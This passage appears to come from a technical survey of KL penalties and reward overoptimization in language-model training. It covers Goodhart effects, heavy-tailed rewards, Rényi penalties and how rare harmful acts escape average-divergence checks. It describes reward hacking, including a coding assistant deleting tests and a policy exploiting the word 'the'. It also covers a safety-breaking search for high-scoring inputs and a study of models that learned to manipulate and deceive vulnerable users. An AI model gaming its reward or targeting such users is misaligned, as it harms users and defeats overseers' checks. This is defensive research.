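In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of KL(π ‖ π₀), and the original policy's average score set to zero, the curves fitted

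R(d) = d · (a − b · d) for best-of-n sampling, and

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to 6 nats and then confirmed its prediction at 10 nats. They caution that the reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to zero, where its slope is infinite.

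In the reinforcement learning formula, the gold score peaks at b · d when d = exp(a/b − 1). It returns to zero when d is e times as large. Since d is the square root of the divergence, the divergence is then about 7.4 times its value at the peak. If a = 1 and b = 0.5, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when the divergence is 7.4 nats. At 55 nats the policy is no better than the original, and at 100 nats its score is −1.5.

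Gao and colleagues explain the two constants by different kinds of error. Some of the proxy's score is noise, and optimization selects for noise along with quality, which makes *a* smaller than the proxy score would suggest. This alone would slow the improvement without reversing it. They attribute the decline, and so most of *b*, to outputs unlike any the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better, which is true at ordinary lengths, and then reward answers that are far too long.

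Larger proxy models had a smaller b, while a stayed nearly constant under reinforcement learning. More preference data also helped beyond about 2,000 comparisons. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

The formula also applies to methods that train on preference data without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) replaced the gold score with the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the model's outputs, and the formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off between divergence and quality but did not stop overoptimization.

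### The penalty and early stopping

Gao and colleagues also ran PPO with KL penalties of various strengths. The gold scores followed the same curve when plotted against KL divergence, regardless of the penalty. A stronger penalty made a run settle at a smaller divergence, where its gold score matched that of an unpenalized run at the same divergence. They call the effect "akin to early stopping".

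At a given divergence, the penalized policies had a higher proxy score but no measurable gain in gold score, so the extra reward was error in the proxy. Gao and colleagues therefore set the penalty to zero in their other experiments. They warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings, and they could not explain why PPO's limit on each update seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

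On this evidence, KL divergence measures how far optimization has gone. If the gold score peaks at 7 nats, stopping at 5 is better than stopping at 50, but a policy that reaches 5 nats with a KL penalty is no better than one that reaches it without. A developer who has no gold model also cannot tell where the peak is, because the proxy score keeps rising after the true quality has begun to fall.

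The meaning of a given KL divergence also depends on the optimization method. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to achieve the same improvement, and more to do the same damage. Some policy changes, such as using a different but equally good greeting, add divergence without affecting either reward. Conversely, Gao and colleagues point out that small, well-targeted changes could alter behaviour substantially within a small KL budget.

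Still, for a model that keeps learning after release, a penalty toward a fixed reference has the practical advantage over early stopping of letting the learning continue while the divergence levels off. The developer has to choose a β that makes the divergence level off before the peak, and choose a new one if the scale of the rewards changes.

Fresh labels can move the peak. Gao and colleagues consider a process that collects new preference data and retrains the proxy k times, with each round covering an equal share of the distance d. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is

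R = d · (a − b · log d + b · log k),

an improvement of b · d · log k over a single round. They expect the formula to fail when the rounds become very short. It also assumes that the new labels come from the same source of truth as the gold score. Feedback from live users may not, and the experiment leaves out any gap between what labelers choose and what people actually want.

### How large a budget the data can support

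Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for how the curve changes with the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. In their model each possible response has a true reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For a policy with a budget of K nats, informed by M comparisons, the average gain in true reward is at most

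σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The limit from K follows from a general inequality. For any function f, its average under the learning policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under the reference. If f is t times the reward's excess over its mean, for some positive t, and rewards are normally distributed, then the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2. Choosing t = √(2K)/σ minimizes this bound, giving σ√(2K). If the rewards are heavy-tailed, the average of the exponential is infinite and the inequality gives no limit.

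The limit from M arises because a response that appears in no comparison looks average. At most, the data can identify the best of the 2M or fewer responses that appear, and the best of N normal draws exceeds the mean by about σ√(2 log N).

Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. Increasing M from 10,000 to a million justifies only about 4.6 more nats and raises the achievable gain by roughly a fifth. In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labeled up to 300,000 pairs for proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The peak gold score closely followed the square root of log M (R² of 0.97 to 0.99 when the labels had no noise). For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted about as well, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form. They used best-of-n sampling and reweighted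 samples, and left policy training and human preferences to future work.

The rule is about average reward, and the budgets it suggests are large for a safety brake. A budget of 9.2 nats, the natural logarithm of 10,000, is enough for the model to always give a response that the reference gives once in 10,000 times. The label errors in the noisy experiments were random, whereas users who consistently reward flattery are wrong in the same direction each time, so more data from them would not justify a larger budget.

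### Elastic Reset

*Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method meant to improve the trade-off between reward and drift, since the KL penalty seemed only to slow training. The method keeps a running average of the learning policy's weights, in which recent versions count most. At long intervals, it replaces the learning policy with this average and resets the average to the starting model. The network that estimates future reward keeps its weights, so the policy recovers quickly after each reset.

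"Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset" compares Elastic Reset with a KL penalty on three tasks. In the first, one model translated French into English and another translated the English into German. Training rewarded only the German, so the English could deteriorate. In the second, a small GPT-2 model continued film reviews in a positive tone. In the third, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model answered technical questions. The baseline on the last two tasks was PPO with a KL penalty. Elastic Reset also used a KL penalty, much weaker than the baseline's on the first two tasks and equal to it on the third. Translation scores are BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations.

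| Task and measure | Before reinforcement learning | KL penalty | Elastic Reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation: German score (higher is better) | – | 33.2 | 32.9 |
| Translation: English score (higher is better) | 36.3 | 30.8 | 36.3 |
| Film reviews: positive tone (higher is better) | 0.489 | 0.596 | 0.611 |
| Film reviews: perplexity (lower is better) | 32.45 | 33.45 | 33.32 |
| Technical answers: gain in reward | 0 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
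| Technical answers: perplexity (lower is better) | 4.43 | 4.62 | 4.57 |
| Technical answers: programming problems solved on the first try | 11.0% | 7.8% | 11.0% |

The result is clearest in translation, where Elastic Reset kept the English intact and lost very little of the German score. On film reviews, the final differences are within the variation between runs. On technical answers, the model trained with the KL penalty still lost almost a third of its success on programming problems, while Elastic Reset preserved it.

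On film reviews, PPO with a larger KL penalty coefficient β achieved a better balance between tone and perplexity, although it trained more slowly. This need not contradict Gao and colleagues, who measured a gold reward instead of perplexity. The penalty may preserve fluent text better than it protects against errors in the reward model.

Noukhovitch and colleagues had no gold model. They judged success with the reward model they were optimizing, or with closely related models, and acknowledge that this could hide overoptimization. They also timed the resets by judging when the model seemed to be overfitting.

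Another weakness of Elastic Reset as a safety anchor is that it returns the policy to an average of its own recent versions, which may itself have drifted. In the translation task, this average was slightly further from the starting model at the second reset than at the first. Noukhovitch and colleagues also tested resetting the policy fully to the starting model. With this full reset, the policy drifted less at high reward but did worse at lower reward. Elastic Reset did better than either kind of reset alone. For a deployed model, a full reset would be a scheduled return to the vetted checkpoint.

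### Reasoning models and tool use

According to Lambert, the KL penalty toward a reference is still the most popular form of regularization in RLHF in 2026. Outside RLHF, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, often train on rewards that a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or code passes its tests. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert reports that developers of these models often dropped the penalty to improve learning, and argues that checkable rewards are much less prone to overoptimization than reward models.

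Dropping the penalty makes sense to the extent that the checker can be trusted. If the reward is accurate, a penalty discourages large improvements and protects against nothing. Lambert shows a run without a penalty, on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, in which the divergence rose and then fluctuated over about a million episodes while the reward climbed, and he considers this healthy. But checkers make mistakes, and without a penalty, no term in the reward limits how far a model goes in exploiting them.

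The developers of GLM-5 removed the KL penalty toward a reference policy to speed up improvement, and Moonshot AI's recipes for its Kimi models, from K2 to K3, use neither a penalty nor a reference policy. In developing TMax, a training recipe for agents that work in the command line, Lambert and his co-workers found that a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they left it out of the final recipe.

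The collapses in TMax came from a mismatch between two copies of the model. One copy, the sampler, generates episodes that may run to 20 turns or more, and training updates the other. By the time an episode reaches the trainer, the weights may have changed, and the two copies may run on software that computes slightly different probabilities. The updates then rely on data from a policy that differs from the one being trained. Instabilities grew when episodes ran beyond 10 turns and did not occur below 5.

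The newer methods therefore limit the distance between the training policy and the sampler. PPO does this using the ratio of a token's probabilities under the two, which is unreliable for rare tokens. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, the ratio is 10, even though the policy has barely changed. Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO) instead uses the difference between the probabilities, 0.0009 in this example, and excludes a token from the update when the difference is too large. According to Lambert, GLM-5 and Kimi use related filters based on the ratio.

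These filters keep training stable, but they don't tie the model to a vetted version. The sampler is a recent copy of the learner, so it is a moving reference and doesn't limit total drift.

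## Heavy-tailed reward error under a small KL budget

When very large proxy rewards are not rare enough, a policy can stay extremely close to the reference and still earn an average proxy reward of any size, while its true utility remains at the reference policy's level. Kwa and colleagues proved this and named it catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

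### Heavy and light tails

Write S(t) for the probability that a response drawn from the reference policy earns a reward above t. The reward is heavy-tailed if

e^(a·t) · S(t) → ∞ as t → ∞, for every a > 0,

which means that S(t) falls more slowly than any exponential, even a very gradual one. Power laws such as S(t) = t⁻³ are heavy-tailed, and so is the lognormal distribution, whose logarithm follows a normal distribution. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed, as is any reward with an upper limit.

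A language model with a limit on response length has finitely many possible responses, so its rewards have a maximum and cannot be strictly heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues count a reward as heavy-tailed in practice if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range.

### The proof

By their Theorem 1, if a reward distribution Q is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for every target M and every ε > 0 there is a distribution P with a mean above M and KL(P ‖ Q) below ε. The proof constructs P in three steps. Shifting the rewards so that Q has mean zero keeps the algebra short.

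First, choose a number c larger than M and a high threshold t. Multiply the probabilities of all rewards above t by one constant so that they add up to c/t, and multiply the rest by another so that they add up to 1 − c/t.

Second, check the mean. The change moves a probability of c/t − S(t) from rewards below t to rewards above it. The rewards above t average more than t, and those below average less than zero, so the mean rises by more than

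t · (c/t − S(t)) = c − t · S(t).

Because Q has a finite mean, t · S(t) goes to zero as t grows, so the rise is at least about c when t is large.

Third, check the divergence. There are only two density ratios, one on each side of t, so

KL(P ‖ Q) = (c/t) · log[(c/t) / S(t)] + (1 − c/t) · log[(1 − c/t) / (1 − S(t))].

The second term is negative once c/t exceeds S(t). The first is at most (c/t) · log(1/S(t)). A heavy tail means that, for any a > 0, S(t) exceeds e^(−a·t) when t is large enough, so log(1/S(t)) is less than a · t. The divergence is then less than (c/t) · a · t = a · c. Since a can be arbitrarily small, the divergence goes to zero while the mean stays at least about c higher.

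Making a reward above t certain requires a KL divergence of log(1/S(t)) nats from the reference policy. The policy in the proof produces such a reward only a fraction c/t of the time, so its divergence is roughly that fraction of log(1/S(t)). With an exponential tail, S(t) = e^(−t), log(1/S(t)) equals t, so the policy's divergence is about c nats whatever the threshold. With a heavy tail, log(1/S(t)) grows more slowly than t, so a higher threshold gives the same gain in expected reward with a smaller divergence.

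The table compares three tails. In each case, the policy gives either probability 0.01 to rewards above 1,000 or probability 0.00001 to rewards above 1,000,000.

| Tail of the reward | Probability and threshold | Rise in average reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, t⁻³ | 0.01 above 1,000 | 15 | 0.15 |
| Power law, t⁻³ | 0.00001 above 1,000,000 | 15 | 0.0003 |
| Lognormal | 0.01 above 1,000 | 12 | 0.21 |
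| Lognormal | 0.00001 above 1,000,000 | 11 | 0.0009 |
| Exponential, e^(−t) | 0.01 above 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Exponential, e^(−t) | 0.00001 above 1,000,000 | 10 | 10 |

Under the exponential tail, a KL budget of 0.15 nats can raise the average by at most about 0.65, and a budget of 0.0003 nats by at most about 0.025.

### From reward distributions to language models

Theorem 1 is about distributions of numbers, but a trainer can only change a policy. Theorem 3 extends the result to policies when each action leads to one definite next state and the reward depends only on the final state. Chatbot replies meet these conditions because each token extends the text and the reward model scores the finished reply. The proof constructs a new policy by multiplying the probability of each response under the reference policy by a factor that depends only on its reward. Responses with equal rewards keep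 their relative proportions, so the KL divergence between the new policy and the reference policy equals the divergence between their reward distributions. Therefore, if the reward of the reference policy's responses is heavy-tailed, then for any M and any ε > 0, some policy has an average reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference policy below ε.

Theorem 2 covers quantities that are light-tailed under the reference policy. A finite KL budget limits the average of such a quantity, and the possible gain shrinks to zero with the budget. Corollary 1 combines the two theorems for the case where the true utility V is light-tailed and the reward error X makes the proxy reward U heavy-tailed. As the KL divergence goes to zero, the average of U can go to infinity while the average of V approaches a value no higher than the reference policy's. None of these results requires X and V to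 be independent.

The corollary only rules out improvement. Theorem 1 applies equally to losses, so if the true utility has a heavy tail on its bad side, with rare but extremely harmful outcomes, a policy with almost no divergence from the reference can be far worse than it on average. Training would favour such a policy only if the proxy rewarded the harmful outcomes.

With a heavy-tailed reward, the sum Z in the closed form for the best policy is infinite for every value of the coefficient β, so the KL-penalized objective has no maximum. A hard KL budget has the same problem, because the average reward has no upper limit within any budget above zero.

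### When the penalty works

Theorem 4 is the favourable result. If X and V are light-tailed, V has no upper limit and U has a continuous distribution, then the average true utility of the best policy goes to infinity as the penalty weight β goes to zero. X and V must also be independent, a condition that Kwa and colleagues give in their discussion but leave out of the formal statement.

The last step of the printed proof appears to assume the conclusion, but because X and V are independent, the result can be proved directly. The best policy multiplies the reference policy's probability of each response by exp(U/β), which equals exp(X/β) · exp(V/β). Given independence, only the second factor changes the distribution of V, and it raises the average of V past any limit as β shrinks. This argument requires the average of exp(U/β) to be finite for every β, which is true of normal distributions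 but not of exponential ones, for which the objective has no maximum once β is small enough.

If V and X are normally distributed with standard deviations of 2 and 1, V accounts for four-fifths of the variance in proxy reward and four-fifths of every gain in it. A budget of 10 nats allows the proxy to rise by 10, and 8 of that is a gain in true value.

Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say it seems to fail in practice. In their counterexample, V is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 for responses with V between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. The proxy is then right on average at every value of V, and neither V nor the error has a heavy tail. But a very high score is far more likely to come from a middling response with a large error than from an excellent one, so selecting for ever higher scores brings the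 average of V back to zero.

They suggest that this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw gold scores fall under optimization even though reward models look light-tailed. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) offers more direct evidence. It reports reward scores for 10,000 responses to each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Correct responses scored higher on average, but incorrect ones may dominate the highest scores. This can happen even with normal distributions. If correct answers average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and incorrect answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 2, an incorrect answer is about 4,700 times as likely as a correct one to score above 6.

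### Whether training finds the harmful policies

Kwa and colleagues prove that harmful policies exist, but they say training need not reach them. Many policies score well under a KL penalty, and which one training reaches depends on how it proceeds. They think it more likely that the reward and the divergence both grow, which could allow the true utility to grow too.

One obstacle is that training can reinforce a high-reward response only after sampling it. With a tail of t⁻³, the reference policy earns a reward above 1,000 once in a billion responses, so a training run that samples a few million will almost certainly not include one. A million responses would contain only about one reward above 100. A deployed model that learns from all its traffic draws far more samples than a laboratory run, so it is more likely to sample and reinforce these rare responses.

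A learner can also climb to extreme rewards in small steps. Kwa and colleagues showed this by training Pythia 1B, a small open model, with PPO. They treated a reward model's score as the true utility and formed the proxy reward by adding an artificial heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. The β controller's KL target stayed at 0.5. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more often than usual. Later it used "the" a very large number of times, and the proxy reward passed a billion. Kwa and colleagues note that the result depends on the training settings and that clipping the rewards would have prevented it.

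The effect also occurs without a KL penalty. Their Theorem 5 replaces the penalty with a rule that accepts only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of V and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually returns the average of V to where it started. In a simulation of best-of-n sampling, they drew V and the error X independently and kept the response with the highest sum, for n up to 65,536. With normal error, V rose steadily with n. With lognormal or moderately heavy-tailed error, V rose at first and then fell, and in five of six such combinations the decline began around n = 100 to 1,000. With infinite-variance error, V never rose noticeably.

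When a developer caps the KL divergence, Kwa and colleagues think the true utility will probably end up near its starting level. They imagine a policy that can vary the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it hacks the reward, and how extreme each hack is. More extreme hacks use more of the KL budget, so the policy has to use less elsewhere. Once hacks supply nearly all the reward, giving up quality loses little reward compared with hacking less often. This argument is informal, and the PPO run is only a demonstration.

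### Bounded rewards and clipping

Capping the reward prevents a small KL divergence from allowing an arbitrarily large rise in average reward. If rewards lie between 0 and B, Pinsker's inequality limits the rise to B · √(KL/2). This limit is only protective if B is small. With B = 1,000,000 and a divergence of only 0.0003 nats, it is about 12,000. Even a small B doesn't prevent ordinary reward hacking, such as the coding assistant deleting tests for a reward of at most 1.

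Developers can limit rewards by clipping, which replaces every reward beyond a chosen value with that value. Reinforcement learning on Atari games commonly clips changes in score to the range from −1 to 1. But if large rewards reflect real outcomes, clipping creates new reward error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares, whose true returns are heavy-tailed. Suppose a trade gains 10 in 99 percent of cases and loses 10,000 in the rest, for an average loss of about 90. If the trainer clips every result to between −100 and 100, the same trade appears to gain about 9 on average, and the agent learns to make it.

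### Measurements of reward models

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for heavy tails, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 shorter sequences generated by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia-based model's scores on random text and Starling's scores on Llama's text were both close to normally distributed. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous. They gave more weight to the Llama result because random text is not a realistic reference policy.

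Random sampling gives little information about events rarer than one in 16,000, so they also searched for high-scoring inputs with a method designed to break models' safety training. It repeatedly replaces several tokens at a time to raise the score. The best input it found scored 2.24. A policy that produced this input 1 percent of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would have a divergence of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.026 in average reward. The divergence is large for such a small gain because the input was very unlikely under Llama, with a log-probability of about −1,340. With the same divergence, a policy could instead produce only the best one in 630,000 of Llama's own responses. They caution that the search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs and that a stronger method might find a heavier tail.

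Later measurements mostly agree. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) used a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, to score 5,000 samples for each of two partial answers to a competition mathematics problem. The upper tail of the scores closely followed that of a normal distribution. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) found it reasonable to model the rewards for a given prompt as a mixture of two normal distributions.

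Estimates of tail shape are easy to get wrong, however. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, measured the tails of toxicity scores for text from four open models. The tail index, the usual statistic, is positive for power laws, zero for tails that fall roughly exponentially or faster, and negative for tails with an upper limit. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise its index by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. The scores were probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, yet the standard method gave indices of 0.9 to 1.2, as if the tails were very heavy. When Zhou converted the probabilities to log-odds, the indices fell to between −0.18 and 0.

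Measuring a reward before training can mislead if the measurement uses a different scale from the one the trainer optimizes. Converting a score can make its tail heavier or lighter, and the theorem applies to the number being optimized. An index of zero also does not rule out catastrophic Goodhart, because the lognormal distribution has an index of zero and is still heavy-tailed in the sense that Theorem 1 requires.

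### Rényi penalties

One response to heavy tails is to replace the KL divergence with a measure that reacts more strongly to large density ratios. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose the Rényi divergence of order α > 1,

D_α(π ‖ π₀) = 1/(α − 1) · log E[ (π/π₀)^(α−1) ],

where the average runs over responses from the learning policy. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio, so a huge ratio on a rare response counts for little. The Rényi divergence averages a power of the ratio before taking the logarithm, so the same response can dominate the result. It approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1 and never decreases as α grows.

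For the t⁻³ tail, giving a probability of 0.01 to rewards above 1,000 produces a KL divergence of 0.15 nats and a Rényi divergence of order 2 of 11.5 nats. Giving a probability of 0.00001 to rewards above 1,000,000 lowers the KL divergence to 0.0003 nats but raises the Rényi divergence to 18.4 nats. A Rényi penalty therefore grows as the exploit moves to more extreme rewards.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average reward can rise by at most σ · √(exp(D₂) − 1), where σ is the reward's standard deviation under the reference policy and D₂ is the Rényi divergence of order 2. For the t⁻³ tail, a D₂ budget of 0.15 nats limits the rise to 0.35. This bound requires a finite variance. Bounding the rise for a tail of t^(−k) takes a divergence of order above k/(k − 1), so a tail of t^(−1.5) needs an order above 3.

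Zhang and colleagues' theorem is less useful for a small budget. It assumes that the tail falls at least as fast as exp(−(t/C)^θ) for some positive θ, up to a constant factor. This allows tails heavier than exponential but excludes power laws and lognormals. The resulting bound is finite but does not shrink to zero with the budget. With θ = 1/2 and α = 2, the bound allows a rise of about 335 · C even when the two policies are identical.

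They also derive the best policy within a Rényi budget. It is proportional to

π₀(y|x) · max(r(y) − s, 0)^(1/(α−1)),

where s is a threshold set by the budget. A response whose reward exceeds s by ten times as much gets ten times the weight at order 2 and only 1.3 times at order 10, whereas under KL the weight grows exponentially. In the coding example, a 1-nat budget of order 2 lets the probability of deleting the test rise from 0.001 to about 0.04, compared with 0.22 for a 1-nat KL budget. If the threshold is high enough to exceed some rewards, the policy drops the responses that earn them, which could include a useful but poorly rewarded habit such as asking for confirmation.

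A Rényi budget and a Rényi penalty differ greatly when rewards are heavy-tailed. A policy that gives only responses with rewards above t has Rényi divergence log(1/S(t)) at every order, which grows more slowly than t when the tail is heavy. With a fixed β, the reward therefore eventually outweighs the penalty. The Rényi penalty prevents the policy from reaching very high reward while staying near the reference, but a large enough reward can still pull it far away. Monitoring the divergence would reveal that movement.

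Zhang and colleagues tested the penalty version. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO for up to 1,500 steps, using a small reward model as the proxy and a stronger one as the gold reward. They made the proxy heavy-tailed by raising the absolute value of each score to the power 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign, because open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. With the power 8, a score of 2 becomes 256 and 0.5 becomes 0.004, while the ranking of responses stays the same. With a KL penalty, the proxy reward generally kept rising with the divergence, but the gold reward rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the gold reward rose and levelled off.

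They also added heavy-tailed Weibull noise to the reward. They report the same contrast, although they show curves with the noisy reward only for Rényi penalties.

In another experiment, the heavy tail came from the reward model's weaknesses. The policy passed token codes directly to an 8-billion-parameter reward model, which can give high scores to meaningless strings. A separate reward model scored the decoded text to provide the gold reward. The gold reward rose and then declined under the KL penalty, but levelled off under Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4.

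These results are encouraging but don't settle whether the Rényi penalty is better or just stronger. Zhang and colleagues set β to 1 for every order, and the Rényi divergence is never smaller than the KL divergence, so a higher order means a heavier penalty on the same policy. A heavier penalty could keep a run on the early, rising part of the curve, which is how Gao and colleagues explained the KL penalty's effect. Tuning β for each order so that all runs reached the same proxy reward would separate the two explanations. The divergence is also harder to measure at high orders because a few rare responses determine it, and Zhang and colleagues estimated it on 16 prompts.

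*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) has a more trustworthy true reward because it uses mathematics and multiple-choice questions whose answers a program can check. It compares ways of choosing among up to 1,024 candidate answers. Exponential weights, which are optimal under a KL penalty, typically improved accuracy at first and then reduced it as the number of candidates grew. Linear weights, the form that order 2 produces, avoided the decline but stopped improving early. A rule that picked an order between 1 and 2 for each prompt was more accurate than linear weights and also avoided the later decline. The rewards were between 0 and 1, and Hsu and colleagues use "heavy tail" to mean that many responses score near the maximum. The benefit of a stronger divergence therefore does not depend on heavy tails in the sense of Theorem 1.

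### Tails in live feedback

A model that learns after release may train on a signal other than a reward model's score, and money is the clearest example of a heavy-tailed one. *Measuring Average Treatment Effect from Heavy-tailed Data* (2019) plots spending per customer in online experiments and finds a right tail heavier than an exponential. *Scalable semiparametric inference for the means of heavy-tailed distributions* (2016) treats weekly spending by eBay users as heavy-tailed and says such tails are common in measures of internet activity. In *Variance Reduction for Heavy-Tailed Monetization Metrics in Ranking Experiments via Post-Stratification* (2026), the top 0.01 percent of users dominate the variance of the value of goods sold, and the usual statistical tests became reliable only when an experiment included at least half of all traffic.

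Engagement may also be heavy-tailed, though the evidence is less direct. In *The Price of Isolation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a large content platform. They consider a heavy tail plausible in how well the best available items match each viewer, and they cite the power law as the classic pattern for the popularity of user-made videos and the lognormal as a common model of how long people engage. A heavy-tailed model fitted to a small pool of content predicted how much engagement would fall when viewers had fewer items to choose from, and the result of a separate experiment on the full catalogue was consistent with it. They also note that engagement always has a practical maximum and that power laws and lognormals are hard to tell apart in data. The difference between the two distributions matters little for a KL penalty, since the lognormal rows in the table above are nearly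 as bad as the power-law ones.

A single click, thumbs-up or kept edit is a yes-or-no event, so it cannot have a heavy tail. A developer who trains directly on these signals therefore has a bounded reward, but loses that bound by fitting a reward model to them and training on its unbounded score. *Beyond Normality* (2025) reports that click-through rates and engagement time depart from a normal distribution in live experiments, but this is a much weaker property than having a heavy tail.

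None of these studies measured the reward for each response of a language model that learns from its users. Most of the spread in spending comes from differences between customers. A policy cannot raise its probability of meeting a rich user, so Theorem 3 does not apply to that part of the tail. The policy can, however, exploit differences in average reward between its own possible responses. If one kind of reply, such as pressure to buy an expensive product, occasionally leads to a very large sale, the policy can give that reply more often.

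Variation between users can still distort training through sampling error. If a customer happens to spend 50,000 after an ordinary reply, the trainer gives that reply a reward of 50,000. The KL penalty is close to zero when the policy has barely changed the reply's probability, so it does almost nothing to offset the error. Averaging over more users reduces the error only slowly when a few of them account for most of the variance.

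## Rare high-stakes behaviour under an average KL budget

Catastrophic Goodhart requires enormous rewards. But an ordinary reward, such as a thumbs-up, can make a rare, enormously harmful act much more common with almost no change in the KL divergence. This is because a response that the learning policy seldom gives adds little to the divergence, however much harm it does.

### The least divergence an event requires

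Let A be any event that a response can bring about, such as a coding assistant deleting the user's backups. Suppose the reference policy causes A with probability p and the learning policy with probability q. For a response in A, the density ratio is q/p multiplied by the ratio of the two policies' conditional probabilities, meaning their probabilities given that A happens. The same holds outside A with (1 − q)/(1 − p). Taking logarithms and averaging gives

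KL(π ‖ π₀) = d(q, p) + q · KL(within A) + (1 − q) · KL(outside A),

where

d(q, p) = q · log(q/p) + (1 − q) · log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)].

The two conditional divergences are never negative, so KL(π ‖ π₀) is at least d(q, p). This is a case of the data-processing inequality, by which grouping outcomes never increases a divergence. A policy attains the minimum if it multiplies π₀'s probability for every response in A by one constant and for every other response by another.

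Suppose the reference policy deletes the backups once in a million responses (p) and the learning policy does so once in a thousand (q). Then q · log(q/p) is 0.0069, (1 − q) · log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) is −0.0010, and the minimum KL divergence is about 0.006 nats. An assistant that gives a million responses a day would go from one deletion a day to a thousand.

If an event has probability p under the reference policy, the learning policy needs a KL divergence of log(1/p) to make it certain. Ziegler and colleagues used a target of 10 nats in one of their tasks, which is enough to make an event certain if its reference probability is at least 1/22,026.

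The divergence can also be concentrated on a small share of prompts. If the learning policy always deletes the backups on one prompt in 10,000, where the reference would do so once in a million times, the divergence on that prompt is 13.8 nats. The average over all prompts is about 0.0014 nats.

Pinsker's inequality does not help here. At 0.006 nats it limits the change in any behaviour's share of responses to about 5.5 percentage points, and the deletions rose by only 0.1 of a point. A limit in percentage points is useful for behaviour such as politeness, where a shift of a few points does little damage, but for an act that should happen once in a million times or never, the relative increase matters.

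This can happen even when the reward has no heavy tail. If deleting the backups earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, the closed-form solution with β = 0.145 multiplies the odds of deletion by about a thousand. The average reward rises by only 0.001, so the change would not be visible in the reward curve either.

### What the average and the samples miss

A KL penalty is equally strict for rare and common kinds of prompts. If a share s of prompts comes from one group of users, that group's contribution to the objective is s · (E[r] − β · KL), with both averages taken over the group's prompts. The share multiplies the reward and the penalty alike, so if the policy can recognize the group, the best responses for that group are the same whether it makes up half the traffic or one user in 10,000. But the group's effect on the average divergence shrinks as s does.

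A hard budget on the average KL has a similar weakness. The best policy within the budget uses the same β on every prompt, so it departs furthest from the reference on prompts where doing so gains the most reward per nat. If a few users give a harmful reply high reward, the policy can use much of the budget on their prompts.

Trainers estimate the divergence from samples, which makes rare changes even harder to detect. If the learning policy deletes backups once in a thousand responses, about 61 percent of batches of 500 responses contain no deletion. The other responses are slightly less likely than under the reference policy, so in these batches the change contributes about −0.001 nats to the estimate, although its true contribution is positive.

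Another problem is that a one-in-10,000 prompt has a 90 percent chance of not appearing in a batch of 1,000. When it does appear, the response's log density ratio of 13.8 is easy to mistake for noise. If a policy has an average divergence of 5 nats and its log ratios are normally distributed, their standard deviation is √10, about 3.2, and two or three ordinary responses in every thousand would have a log ratio above 13.8.

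Trainers can remove part of the blind spot by computing the divergence over the whole vocabulary at each token position, instead of using only the sampled token. If the deletion begins with an unusual token, a rise in that token's probability then adds to the measured divergence even when the model does not choose it. This does not help with prompts missing from the batch, or with acts that begin only after text the model never sampled.

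### Models that learned to pick out vulnerable users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models that behaved well with most simulated users and harmfully with a small minority. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with safety training, and placed it in four settings:

- a therapy chatbot, whose users want to do something harmful and ask for support
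- a booking assistant, whose booking tool always fails out of the user's sight
- a chatbot that gives advice to users who are considering a risky activity for the first time
- a general assistant that answers political questions

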